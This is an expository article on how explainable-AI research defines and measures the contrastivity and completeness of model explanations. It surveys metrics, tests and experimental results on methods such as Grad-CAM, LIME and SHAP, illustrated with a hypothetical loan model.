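# Contrastivity and completeness of machine-learning explanations

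## What do contrastivity and completeness ask of an explanation?

Researchers use contrastivity and completeness to judge explanations of machine-learning models. An explanation is contrastive if it changes when the outcome or the kind of case changes. It is more complete the more of the model's behaviour it covers. Both terms are used in explainable AI, the field that builds and tests methods for making models understandable to people, and each has several meanings there.

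### Models and kinds of explanation

A machine-learning model is a function whose parameters a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output. A classifier chooses among a fixed set of classes. It computes a number for each class, called the score (or logit), and then turns the scores into probabilities. The outcome, or target, is the output someone wants explained. It need not be the one the model ranked first. For example, a doctor may want to know what in a scan counted towards the diagnosis the model ranked second.

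A modern network has millions of parameters or more, so people can't understand the function it computes by reading it directly. An explanation method takes the trained model, usually with one input, and returns something a person can follow. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation broadly, as a presentation in understandable terms of some part of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour.

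A hypothetical bank uses a model to sort 1,000 loan applicants. Eight hundred are salaried, and the model approves them only if their income is high. The other 200 are self-employed, and the model approves them only if their account history is long. Half of the self-employed have a high income and half have a long history, and the two traits are independent, so 50 people have both, 50 have neither, 50 have only a high income, and 50 have only a long history.

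An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an outcome. For one salaried applicant, it might give plus 3 for income and 0 for account history. An attribution over the pixels of an image is a heatmap. A surrogate is a simple model, often a decision tree or a linear formula, that engineers train to imitate a complex one and offer as its explanation. A rule is a condition under which the model gives a certain output, such as "if the applicant is salaried and has a high income, approve". A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a longer account history for a self-employed applicant whom the bank turned down.

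Concept explanations use properties larger than single features, such as stripes in a photograph. Researchers look for the property in the network's internal activations and measure how much it contributes to the output. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. Some language models also write explanations in prose.

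Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global one covers the whole model, though a large enough collection of local explanations can amount to a global one. Most of the methods Nauta and colleagues catalogued are local. Scope matters particularly for completeness, because "income" may explain one salaried applicant's approval well without explaining how the model treats self-employed applicants.

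### Two properties out of twelve

To learn how researchers check the quality of explanations, Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and kept 361 of the 606 candidates they found. They found that researchers often do little checking. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new method, a third offered only a few examples that looked convincing, and 22% included a study with human subjects. Most authors who measured any properties measured one or two.

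The review proposes twelve properties to counter this habit, all with names beginning with "co". Some concern presentation, such as compactness (the explanation is short), and others concern the user, such as coherence (it fits what people already know). Contrastivity and completeness concern content. Contrastivity is how well the explanation distinguishes the outcome in question from other outcomes or events, which the review summarises as answering "why not?" or "what if?" questions. Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation describes.

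Now suppose the bank gives all 1,000 applicants the same reason, "income". This explanation fails on contrastivity because salaried and self-employed applicants get the same reason even though the model applies different rules to them. It also fails on completeness because it omits account history, which determines the decision for every self-employed applicant. Both failures are easy to miss because the rule "approve if income is high" matches the model's decision for 900 of the 1,000 applicants.

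Completeness is closely related to correctness, which is whether the explanation is true of the model. In the usual comparison with the courtroom oath, completeness is "the whole truth" and correctness is "nothing but the truth". "For salaried applicants, income decides" is correct but incomplete. "Employment, income, account history and postcode decide" is complete but partly incorrect, because the model does not use the postcode. The bank's blanket explanation, "income", is neither correct nor complete, because it omits a rule and gives 200 people a reason that played no part in their case.

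*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes a qualitative study from 2013 in which Kulesza and colleagues varied the two properties in a recommendation system's explanations. They found that completeness was important for participants to form an accurate picture of how the system worked. However, Nauta and colleagues want completeness balanced against compactness, so that the explanation does not overwhelm its reader.

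The two properties are harder to separate in measurement. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that widely used perturbation tests, in which researchers alter input features and observe the output, measure a mix of correctness, completeness and compactness. The mix depends on the order in which researchers remove features. If they delete the features that an attribution ranks highest and the score drops sharply, those features mattered, which is evidence of correctness. If they delete the lowest-ranked features first and the score holds, the remaining features were enough to produce it, which is evidence of completeness.

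### Why this rather than that?

The idea that explanations should be contrastive is older than machine learning. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, the philosopher Peter Lipton observes that many why-questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when the speaker doesn't state Q. P, the fact, is what happened, and Q, the foil, is the alternative that did not. What counts as an answer depends on the foil. For example, a rise in temperature may explain why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass.

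According to Lipton, a good explanation cites a cause that made the difference between fact and foil. His example is paresis, a partial paralysis that syphilis can cause. Smith's syphilis may explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis if Jones did not have syphilis, but it cannot explain why Smith rather than Doe developed it if Doe had syphilis too.

The loan model provides a case like that of Smith and Doe. Two self-employed applicants both have high incomes, but only the one with the longer account history gets the loan. Income doesn't explain why the second applicant was refused and the first was not, because it was the same for both.

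Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this line of thought to computer science after surveying more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He makes a stronger claim than Lipton, that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, rather than simply why P happened. They ask because something surprised them, and Q, the foil, is what they had expected. The foil therefore also points to the part of the system they do not understand.

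Miller's other argument for contrast is that a contrastive explanation can cite fewer causes. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to point to the six legs, without mentioning wings, eyes or stingers. A full explanation of why the label is "beetle" would have to cite every cause. So would an explanation with "not a beetle" as the foil, as Lipton showed in the work Miller draws on.

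Philosophers still disagree about whether every explanation is contrastive. Miller himself notes an objection from Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that a plain question such as "Why does this object have this property?" can come from simple curiosity and need not have a hidden foil. Shan describes three views in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*. One camp holds that all scientific explanations are contrastive, another that none genuinely are, and a compatibilist view holds that the dispute is about language. Many questions are contrastive, which is reason enough to test whether a machine-learning explanation method can answer them, even if some explanations are not contrastive.

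The usual tests, however, are much weaker than Lipton's and Miller's requirements. A method that draws one heatmap for "beetle" and a visibly different one for "spider" passes, even if neither map isolates what distinguishes a beetle from a spider. Miller made this complaint about most research of his day, which addressed contrastive questions without giving contrastive explanations. He objected that two full explanations side by side leave the user to find the difference.

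The two properties are also in some tension. A good contrastive answer deliberately leaves out most of the causes, and Miller thinks complete explanations place too great a burden on people. An explanation can give one applicant all the information they need and still describe the model poorly.

### What contrastivity compares

Van Bouwel and Weber sort contrastive questions by whether they compare two properties of one object, two objects, or one object at two times. The first two types correspond directly to ways researchers test explanations.

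In the first kind of test, the input stays fixed and only the outcome being explained changes. The explanation for one class should differ from the explanation for another, which Nauta and colleagues call target sensitivity. Researchers might compare the heatmaps for a photograph's most and least likely classes, or for its top class and one picked at random.

The second kind compares inputs, most simply by measuring the share of input pairs that receive different explanations. The sources differ on which pairs should. Nauta and colleagues credit Honegger with requiring dissimilar explanations for instances "from different populations", but the separability axiom in Honegger's *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) covers any two non-identical inputs. Under the axiom, the bank must give different reasons to any two applicants whose details differ at all, even if both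 are salaried, rather than only to applicants from different populations, such as salaried and self-employed.

*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses "contrastivity" in yet another sense, as the counterpart of continuity. Continuity requires that small changes to the input leave the explanation unchanged. If a change to the input noticeably alters the output, contrastivity requires the explanation to change too. Because the input and output change together, passing this test doesn't show which one the explanation responded to. Nauta and colleagues also include under contrastivity a test that checks whether explanations differ between a model trained on the real labels and one trained on scrambled labels.

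None of these tests establishes that the differing explanations are true. For populations, a separate property called homogeneity partly fills that gap. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Chen, Subhash and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the requirement that an explanation accurately reflect the model's decision-making in every subgroup. If the bank told its self-employed applicants "postcode" and everyone else "income", the explanations would pass the contrastivity test because they differ between the two populations, but they would still fail homogeneity. Chen and colleagues wrote their survey partly because authors use the same term for different properties and different terms for the same property.

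### What completeness counts

Nauta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of completeness. Output-completeness is how fully the explanation accounts for the model's outputs, and reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal computation it describes. One way to check output-completeness is to give the model only the features that the explanation picks out and see whether the decision stays the same. Another is to count how often a surrogate model agrees with the original.

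A method can reproduce all of a model's outputs without showing how the model reached them. A four-leaf decision tree that splits on employment and then on income or account history would reproduce all 1,000 loan decisions but reveal nothing about the network that made them. A printout of the network's every parameter and operation would be fully reasoning-complete, but no applicant could use it. Nauta and colleagues treat the right amount of completeness as a design choice that depends on context, and they found that researchers often assess reasoning-completeness only qualitatively.

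A third sense, additive completeness, is the axiom that attributions sum to the model's output minus its output on a reference input. The axiom constrains only the total, not how it is divided among features, so an attribution that assigned the whole sum to income would satisfy it even for a self-employed applicant.

The fourth sense is availability, or coverage, which is whether every input has an explanation. A rule set that dealt only with salaried applicants would cover 800 of the 1,000. The bank has perfect coverage because it gives every applicant the same reason, "income". High coverage therefore has little value until someone has checked what the explanations contain.

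*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, argues that no single formal sense of completeness is adequate. It defines an explanation as complete when it covers enough of the relevant behaviour, evidence or decision logic for its intended use, and it asks authors to specify what an explanation covers and why that is enough. By this standard, the reason for one decision is enough for a refused applicant but not for an auditor, who also needs the rule for the self-employed. The paper also reports a survey in which 44.1% of practitioners did not know how to assess the quality of an explanation.

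### A rival classification

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), the most extensive recent review, places contrastivity and completeness under other headings. It draws on 362 publications that propose evaluation metrics, condenses the metrics into 41 groups and sorts these under seven goals. Parsimony and plausibility concern how people take in an explanation, while coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency concern its technical soundness. The scheme covers attributions, concepts, examples (including counterfactuals), surrogates and natural-language explanations, but has no category for circuits.

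Dembinsky and colleagues group completeness with correctness under fidelity. They use the term more broadly than Nauta and colleagues' review, where fidelity is a measure of output-completeness, which is how far an explanation, such as a surrogate or a rule, gives the same outputs as the model on the same inputs. Dembinsky and colleagues grant that completeness and correctness are different concepts. They merge them because a heatmap that misses a relevant feature and one that adds an irrelevant feature both misrepresent the model, and because the metrics cannot cleanly separate the two faults. This is a fair description of the metrics, but it hides which fault an explanation has, and a developer would want to know that to decide whether to add missing information or correct what is already there.

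Dembinsky and colleagues classify contrastivity under plausibility, the fit between explanations and human expectations, because people expect different cases to have different explanations. Comparisons between inputs also count partly towards fidelity, but comparisons between outcomes don't. This matters because they treat fidelity as the foundation of evaluation and would assess plausibility only once an explanation is technically sound.

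That ranking understates the test's importance. If a model relies on different features for two outcomes, the same attribution cannot be true of both, whatever people expect. If it relies on the same features in the same way, identical explanations are right, and insisting on a difference would be a matter of taste. Which case applies depends on the model. With the bank's model, it would be false to tell a self-employed applicant with a high income and a short account history that "income" was the reason for a refusal, and the lack of contrast between the two populations is a symptom of that error.

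## How is it tested whether an explanation changes with the outcome it explains?

To test target sensitivity, a researcher might take a photograph of a cat beside a dog, run the explanation method once for "cat" and once for "dog", and compare the two heatmaps. The photograph and the model stay the same, so any difference between the heatmaps must come from the change of outcome, unless the method is partly random.

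Researchers have to decide how to measure the difference and which second outcome to use. Either decision can determine whether a method passes.

### Counting the features that differ

Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined contrastivity as a ratio. A cut-off first turns each heatmap into a binary map, in which a feature is either highlighted or not. The Hamming distance between two binary maps is the number of features that only one of them highlights. Pope and colleagues divide this by the number of features that at least one map highlights:

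contrastivity = (features in exactly one map) / (features in either map)

For example, suppose the map for one class highlights features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the map for the other highlights 3, 4 and 5. Three of the five highlighted features (1, 2 and 5) appear in only one map, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Identical maps score 0, and maps with nothing in common score 1. The score leaves out features that neither map highlights, because most pixels in an image are usually blank in both maps and counting them would make any two small maps look alike. The drawback is that a feature just above the cut-off counts as much as the most important one.

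Pope and colleagues wanted to find functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give a molecule a property such as toxicity. They trained neural networks on molecules represented as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each of their three datasets had a positive and a negative class. BBBP labels 2,039 molecules by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, BACE labels 1,512 by whether they inhibit a human enzyme, and the TOX21 task labels 6,192 by whether they activate the oestrogen receptor.

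They compared several explanation methods. Contrastive gradient measures how much small changes to an atom's descriptors would raise the class score. Grad-CAM weights the activations in one layer of the network by their influence on the class score and keeps only the positive results. A variant averages Grad-CAM over all layers. Excitation backpropagation starts from the class score and passes importance back through the network along positive weights. It also has a contrastive variant.

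Besides contrastivity, the researchers measured what they call fidelity, which is how far accuracy fell when they removed the highlighted atoms. This differs from the fidelity of a surrogate. They also measured sparsity, the share of atoms that neither map highlights. The figures below are for BBBP, BACE and TOX21, in that order.

| Method | Contrastivity (%) | Fall in accuracy | Sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
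| Contrastive gradient | 0.45 / 0.77 / 0.20 | 0.19 / 0.38 / 0.53 | 0.22 / 0.28 / 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 99.99 / 100.0 / 99.99 | 0.17 / 0.36 / 0.11 | 6.26 / 9.36 / 4.86 |
| Grad-CAM, all layers | 41.06 / 29.22 / 44.03 | 0.17 / 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 50.87 / 60.29 / 49.06 | 0.18 / 0.38 / 0.19 | 40.35 / 51.40 / 30.12 |
| Contrastive variant | 96.97 / 97.04 / 97.23 | 0.18 / 0.35 / 0.12 | 40.54 / 53.01 / 31.31 |

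Contrastive gradient scored below 1% on contrastivity on all three datasets, but it had the highest fidelity on two of them and tied for the highest on the third. Pope and colleagues concluded that it was unsuitable for class-specific explanations and preferred Grad-CAM for general use.

The fidelity result may be partly due to how many atoms were deleted. The gradient method's two maps were nearly identical and together covered more than 99% of the atoms, so each must have covered almost the whole molecule. Deleting that many atoms would damage most predictions, even if the map were poor.

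Earlier experiments also gave Grad-CAM some support. The substructures it highlighted most often included halogens for the blood–brain barrier task and aromatic rings for the oestrogen receptor task, and the experiments had linked each to the property being predicted.

### Other ways to compare two maps

Other measures keep the numbers in the maps instead of applying a cut-off. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two maps, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose one map gives three features the values 4, 2 and 0, and the other gives them 1, 2 and 4. The absolute differences are 3, 0 and 4, so the L1 distance is 7 and the L2 distance is 5. The L2 distance gives more weight to large differences than the L1 distance does.

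Doubling every value in a map changes both distances but not the pattern, so researchers usually rescale the maps first. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) compared rescaled maps of one photograph for two classes, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance backwards through the network. The L1 distance between the maps was 0.000371, so the method gave practically the same explanation for both classes.

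*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) reports the L2 distance between maps for different classes, averaged over 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes. Plain gradient maps differed much more between classes than maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, two methods that modify the gradient. The same gap appeared in an untrained network with random weights. A large distance therefore shows that a method responds to the choice of class, but not that its maps contain anything the network has learned.

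The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images, one small region at a time, and equals 1 when they are identical. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023), which compares saliency maps before and after randomising a network's weights, counts two maps as different if their SSIM is below 0.99. It bases this threshold on earlier research into how similar two images look to people. This assumes that maps that look alike also give similar explanations, which is not always true. If a small highlight moves from a cat's ear to the ear of a dog in the same picture, most of the map is unchanged and SSIM may stay high, although the explanation now points to a different animal.

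Contrastivity can also be measured as the correlation between the maps for two classes, where lower is better, the reverse of Pope's ratio. In *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022) describe Pope's ratio in words but give a correlation as the formula. Readers therefore can't compare scores from different papers without knowing which version each one used.

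### Choosing the second outcome

In the random logit test, researchers compare the map for the correct class with the map for a class picked at random. Sixt and colleagues ran it on 200 ImageNet photographs and measured similarity with SSIM. One group of backpropagation methods scored very close to 1, so their maps barely depended on the class. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes a version of the test that compares the explanations for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes, because a network is unlikely to use the same evidence for both. The paper treats low similarity between the two explanations as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

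A class picked at random from 1,000 is usually absent from the photograph, and so is the lowest-scoring class. The tests require the map for the absent class to be different, but they don't specify what it should show. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) specify in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that the map should be empty if the image contains no evidence for the class.

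Wagner and colleagues' own method shows why this stricter demand is useful. In the version they tested, an algorithm starts from a blank grey image and restores parts of the original until the network assigns the target class a high probability. The restored parts are the explanation. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used the least likely class to represent a class with no evidence.

Without safeguards, the algorithm produced an "explanation" for the absent class every time on all four networks tested. From a picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, it assembled a pattern, consisting mainly of artificial structures, that the network classified as a limousine with probability 1. Wagner and colleagues then blocked any change that would activate a neuron more strongly than the original photograph had. The failure rate dropped to 0.2% (two photographs) on one network and to zero on the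 other three.

Pope's ratio could easily miss this failure, because the score is close to 1 if the lizard map and the false limousine map highlight different pixels.

The empty-map test applies only to evidence in favour of a class, because a map that also shows evidence against "limousine" could rightly highlight the lizard. The test also fails if researchers rescale every map to the same range before comparing them, since a nearly empty map then looks as strong as any other.

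### Inputs with known evidence

A comparison is more informative if researchers know in advance which features each map should highlight. FunnyBirds contains computer-generated birds assembled from known parts, such as beaks, wings and tails. *ConEx* (2026) describes the FunnyBirds target sensitivity test, in which researchers choose two classes for each picture so that the bird has two parts typical of the first class and two different parts typical of the second.

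The explanation method scores half a point if the first class's parts receive more importance in the first class's map than in the second's, and another half if the reverse holds for the second class's parts. Identical maps score zero, and random maps score about half a point on average. Unlike the distance measures, this score depends on whether the maps differ in the right direction. However, it assumes that the network recognises each class by the parts its designers intended.

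Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Explanations Explain?* that a model may not use different features for different classes in natural photographs. They therefore used the model itself to create evidence for one class but not another. They started with an image of random noise and, keeping the network fixed, optimised the pixels in a small patch to raise the score of class A while penalising any effect on the score of class B.

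In the double-feature test, the image contains one patch for class A and another for class B. When the explained class switches from A to B, the importance should move from the first patch to the second. Khakzar and colleagues compare the importance maps for the two classes, adding up the smaller of the two values at each pixel in the patches. They then divide this sum by the total importance that the maps give to their own classes' patches. Suppose the map for A gives 8 units to A's patch and 2 to B's, and the map for B does the opposite. If each patch is a single pixel, the score is (2 + 2) / (8 + 8), or 0.25. A complete switch scores 0 and identical maps score 1.

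In the single-feature test, the image contains only the patch for A, so the map for B should not highlight it. For each map, the researchers divide the average importance inside the patch by the average outside it, then correlate these ratios between the two classes. Low scores are again better.

| Method | Double-feature score | Single-feature score |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.039 | 0.759 |
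| Grad-CAM | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| Information bottleneck (IBA) | 0.191 | 0.295 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.469 | 0.845 |
| Gradient | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.507 | 0.934 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.555 | 0.979 |
| FullGrad | 0.931 | 0.951 |

Khakzar and colleagues judged that extremal perturbation, Grad-CAM and the information bottleneck method passed the double-feature test. Only Grad-CAM clearly passed the single-feature test, with the information bottleneck method some way behind.

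Extremal perturbation went from the best score to a poor one. It searches for the smallest region that preserves the model's output, and the information bottleneck method works similarly. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that such methods may highlight the only predictive feature in the image, even when it predicts another class. A test whose images always contain evidence for both classes would not reveal this weakness.

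The results also depended on where in the network researchers applied a method. When Khakzar and colleagues moved Grad-CAM++ from the last group of layers to the first, its double-feature score rose from 0.469 to 0.977, which means its maps became almost the same for both classes. The information bottleneck method's score rose from 0.191 to 0.327.

These tests give better reason to expect a difference than photographs do, but patches on random noise are unlike the images people use the network on. The single-feature score also has a weakness, because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their size. If the map for B always gave A's patch a tenth of the relative importance that the map for A did, the correlation would be 1, the worst possible score, even though the method's explanation of B gave the patch little weight.

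### When the score says little about the method

Many models with two classes compute only one score. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (2024) deals with such models, where a score above zero means the positive class, a score below zero means the negative class, and a more negative score is stronger support for the negative class. The score for one class is therefore the negative of the score for the other. In many attribution methods, changing the sign of the score changes the sign of every attribution, so the attribution map for one class is also the negative of the map for the other.

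Suppose the bank's model works this way, and an attribution for "approve" gives +3 to income and −2 to account history. The attribution for "refuse" is then −3 and +2. If the method displays only the size of each number, the two maps are identical and Pope's ratio is 0. If it displays only positive numbers, one map highlights income, the other highlights account history, and the ratio is 1. Random numbers would give the same two results, as long as they included both signs. So on a single-score model, the ratio measures how the method treats minus signs, not whether its attributions are true.

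Correlation has the same problem. The two signed maps have a correlation of −1, which means perfect contrast if the sign counts and no contrast if the researcher takes the absolute value.

This probably explains much of the result on molecules. Pope and colleagues used networks with two scores whose difference alone determined the probabilities. Training therefore pushes the two scores in opposite directions, and their maps tend to become near opposites. Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so its maps would hardly overlap, which fits its contrastivity scores of almost 100%. The gradient method keeps the positive values from a list of descriptors for each atom. Almost every atom is likely to have some positive values for either class, so both maps would highlight nearly everything. The gap between the two methods is real, but it is weak evidence that Grad-CAM describes the network better.

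Adding more classes removes this problem, but the score still needs a baseline. If two maps each highlight a random half of the features, Pope's ratio will be about 0.67, higher than the 0.6 in the worked example. If each highlights a random tenth, it will be about 0.95. Methods that highlight few features thus have an advantage, so a useful comparison would set each method against random maps that highlight the same number of features. Dembinsky and colleagues list only five publications that propose metrics for contrast between outputs, and note that few metrics of any kind have a clear threshold for a good score.

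A high score isn't always desirable either, because similar classes may rightly share evidence. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017) gives an example from a network that classifies cats. When the explained class changed from "tabby" to "jaguar" for a picture of a tabby, the map highlighted only the features the two animals share. It is reasonable to count those features as evidence for "jaguar", and a method that scored higher by avoiding the overlap would be less accurate.

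*Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) proposes that the similarity of two heatmaps should ideally be proportional to how closely related their classes are. The maps for "husky" and "flute" should then differ more than those for two breeds of dog. This is a better target than maximum difference, but it relies on a human classification of how the classes are related. A network may distinguish two similar breeds by the backgrounds in their photographs, in which case very different maps would be correct.

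## Do different inputs and different populations get different explanations?

Target sensitivity keeps the input fixed and changes the outcome. Researchers can also test contrastivity by changing the input, for example by checking whether two applicants the bank refuses get different reasons. Several reviews trace this test to Milo Honegger's 2018 master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*.

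### Three axioms

Honegger wanted to compare explanation methods without relying on user questionnaires. The thesis sets out three axioms for methods that give each feature a number. In these axioms, an object is one row of data, such as a house, together with the model's prediction for it.

- Identity: identical objects must have identical explanations.
- Separability: non-identical objects cannot have identical explanations.
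- Stability: similar objects must have similar explanations.

If d is a distance and e(a) is the explanation of object a, separability is:

d(a, b) ≠ 0 ⟹ d(e(a), e(b)) > 0, for all a and b

The two explanations may use the same features, as long as at least one attribution value differs. Two different houses need different attributions even if the model values them at the same price.

The separability axiom assumes that the model has no more degrees of freedom than it needs, which in practice means that it has no irrelevant features. Honegger gives the example of two fraudulent card transactions that differ only in the weather, which has no bearing on fraud. They should have the same explanation, but separability requires different ones.

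Few real models meet this assumption for every prediction. The bank's model never uses the postcode, and it does not use account history for any of the 800 salaried applicants. Two salaried applicants with the same income but different account histories should therefore get the same reason.

### House prices and machine failures

Honegger tested two popular methods. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP starts from the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. It divides this difference among the features according to how much each one changes the prediction, on average, when added to different combinations of the others.

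The first experiment used a model of 100 decision trees that predicted house prices in the Seattle area from 16 features. The second used hourly readings from 100 machines to predict which of four components would fail, if any. Because the second dataset was much larger, Honegger counted duplicate explanations instead of comparing every pair.

| Test | LIME failures | SHAP failures |
|---|---|---|
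| House prices, identity (5,355 houses) | 5,355 | 0 |
| House prices, separability (28,670,670 pairs) | 134 | 28 |
| Machine failures, tree model, duplicates (218,115 explanations) | 22,163 | 312 |
| Machine failures, neural network, duplicates (5,456 explanations) | 0 | 0 |

LIME failed the identity test on every house because it draws new random copies each time it runs, so its numbers change unless the user fixes the random seed.

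The number of pairs is 5,355 × 5,354, which counts each pair in both orders. If Honegger counted the violations in the same way, LIME gave the same explanation to 67 pairs of houses and SHAP to 14. Some of these may not be errors, because decision trees split features at thresholds, and two houses that fall on the same side of every threshold follow the same path through every tree.

On the machine data, about 10% of LIME's explanations for the tree model were duplicates. This is odd for a method that fails identity, since fresh random samples should almost never produce exactly the same numbers. A fixed seed or rounding could explain the duplicates.

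Honegger suggested that both methods produce more duplicates as the number of explanations grows. This is expected, because the larger sample contained about 1,600 times as many pairs. But the model also changed from trees to a neural network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sample size from that of the model.

The thesis measures stability differently for price predictions and class predictions. For each house, Honegger ranked the other houses by how similar they were to it and by how similar their explanations were to its own, then correlated the two rankings. The median correlation was 0.50 for LIME and 0.72 for SHAP.

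For the machines, all cases with the same predicted class should have explanations in the same cluster. Honegger grouped the explanations into five clusters and compared each with one predicted class, dividing the number of cases in both by the number in either. With the tree model, LIME and SHAP both scored above 0.9 for every class. With the neural network, LIME scored 0.74 and SHAP 0.97 for failures of the first component.

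Those scores came from k-means clustering that started from the average explanation of each class, a strong hint about where the clusters should be. Honegger also clustered the neural network's explanations with a hierarchical algorithm that had no such hint. SHAP's scores stayed the same, but LIME's score for the third component fell from 0.94 to 0.53.

### How noise passes

Separability is a weak test. A method that ignored the model and returned random numbers would score close to 100%, because two lists of random numbers are almost never identical. The randomness that made LIME fail the identity test also made separability easier to pass.

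Even with the identity axiom added, a method could satisfy both axioms without revealing anything about the model. It could convert each applicant's details into a fixed but arbitrary list of numbers, like a checksum, so that the same applicant always got the same list and different applicants got different ones. A test for stability would expose this method, because similar applicants would get unrelated lists.

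An online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, measures separability as the share of inputs, or of pairs of inputs, that receive different explanations. A higher share counts as better contrastivity. For the bank, the correct explanation is income for salaried applicants and account history for self-employed applicants. These explanations would differ for only 32% of pairs, compared with 0% if every applicant were given "income" as the reason and nearly 100% if the explanations were random numbers.

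The score also depends on whether it counts inputs or pairs. Suppose the bank gives each of 100 stock explanations to ten applicants. About 99% of pairs of applicants get different explanations, although every applicant shares one with nine others. LIME's 99.9995% on the house pairs is therefore less impressive than it looks.

Similar measures exist for methods that explain a prediction by showing cases from the training data. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) measures how often each case is reused and how much two randomly chosen explanations overlap. *Tabular diffusion counterfactual explanations* measures the distance between the counterfactuals given for different inputs. A low value means the method steers everyone towards the same point, as if the bank told every refused applicant to become the same ideal customer. Random examples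 and random counterfactuals would also do well on these measures.

One remedy is to measure the noise first. *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* measures how much an explanation changes between runs on the same input, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) uses such changes as a noise floor. Researchers could then count two applicants' explanations as different only if they differ more than repeated explanations of one applicant do. The 2026 paper describes both SHAP and LIME as stochastic, so SHAP's perfect identity score in the thesis may not carry over to every version and setting.

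This matters even when the bank reports only the most important features. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses "separability" in another sense, to mean that the top features' scores are clearly separated from the others within one explanation. On a customer-churn dataset, LIME's top four features were clearly separated in about 30% of 50 cases. Two customers' top-four lists may therefore differ only because of random sampling.

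### Where the populations come from

Nauta and colleagues attribute the phrase "from different populations" to Honegger, but the axiom in Honegger's thesis doesn't include it. Two other works that restate the axiom, *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) and *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022), don't mention populations either, so the wording probably originated with Nauta and colleagues. They may have been thinking of Honegger's classification experiment, where each predicted class should have its own cluster of explanations.

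The change improves the test. Two salaried applicants may now share a reason, which removes much of the problem with irrelevant features. "Dissimilar" is also a stronger requirement than "not identical", so a difference in the fifth decimal place no longer counts. Researchers can exclude noise by checking that explanations differ more between populations than within them. As with outcomes, they should expect a difference only if the model treats the two groups differently.

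There is also a philosophical case for comparing groups. Miller credits Hesslow with the first clear definition of contrastive explanation, in which an explanation accounts for a difference between an object and a reference class. For a rejected self-employed applicant with a high income, the reference class might be salaried applicants with equally high incomes, all of whom the bank approved. The explanation then has to cite what sets this applicant apart, which is that the bank judges self-employed people on account history and this applicant's is short.

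*Why this and not that?* (2025) presents a logical framework in which a separator is a property that every member of one set has and no member of the other has. Among the bank's explanations, "cites account history" would be a separator if it were true of every explanation for a self-employed applicant and none for a salaried one. Real explanations rarely meet such a strict condition, so researchers usually need a statistical measure of the difference between groups.

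### Training a second classifier

*Agree to Disagree* (2021) measures how much explanations from two neural networks of identical design differ by training a classifier to tell them apart and comparing its accuracy with a random baseline. The same approach would work for populations, where the classifier would predict from an explanation alone whether the applicant is salaried or self-employed. Always guessing "salaried" would be right 80% of the time, so only accuracy above 80% would be evidence that the two groups get different explanations.

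The paper measured accuracy on the training data. A flexible classifier can memorise even random explanations, so accuracy on new explanations would be a safer measure. Random explanations would then score poorly, because they contain nothing that helps the classifier with new cases.

Nauta and colleagues use the term target discriminativeness for a similar test that compares outcomes instead of populations. Researchers train a second classifier to predict the correct outcome from the explanation, or cluster the explanations and compare the clusters with the outcomes. In another version, they remove the explanation from the input and measure how much of the outcome they can still reconstruct. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) lists the test for image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples,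 such as a typical beak.

The studies that Nauta and colleagues describe score explanations against the true label rather than the model's prediction. If the model mistakes a dog for a cat, an accurate explanation of the mistake will point to "cat" and lower the score. Honegger avoided this problem by comparing explanations with the model's predictions.

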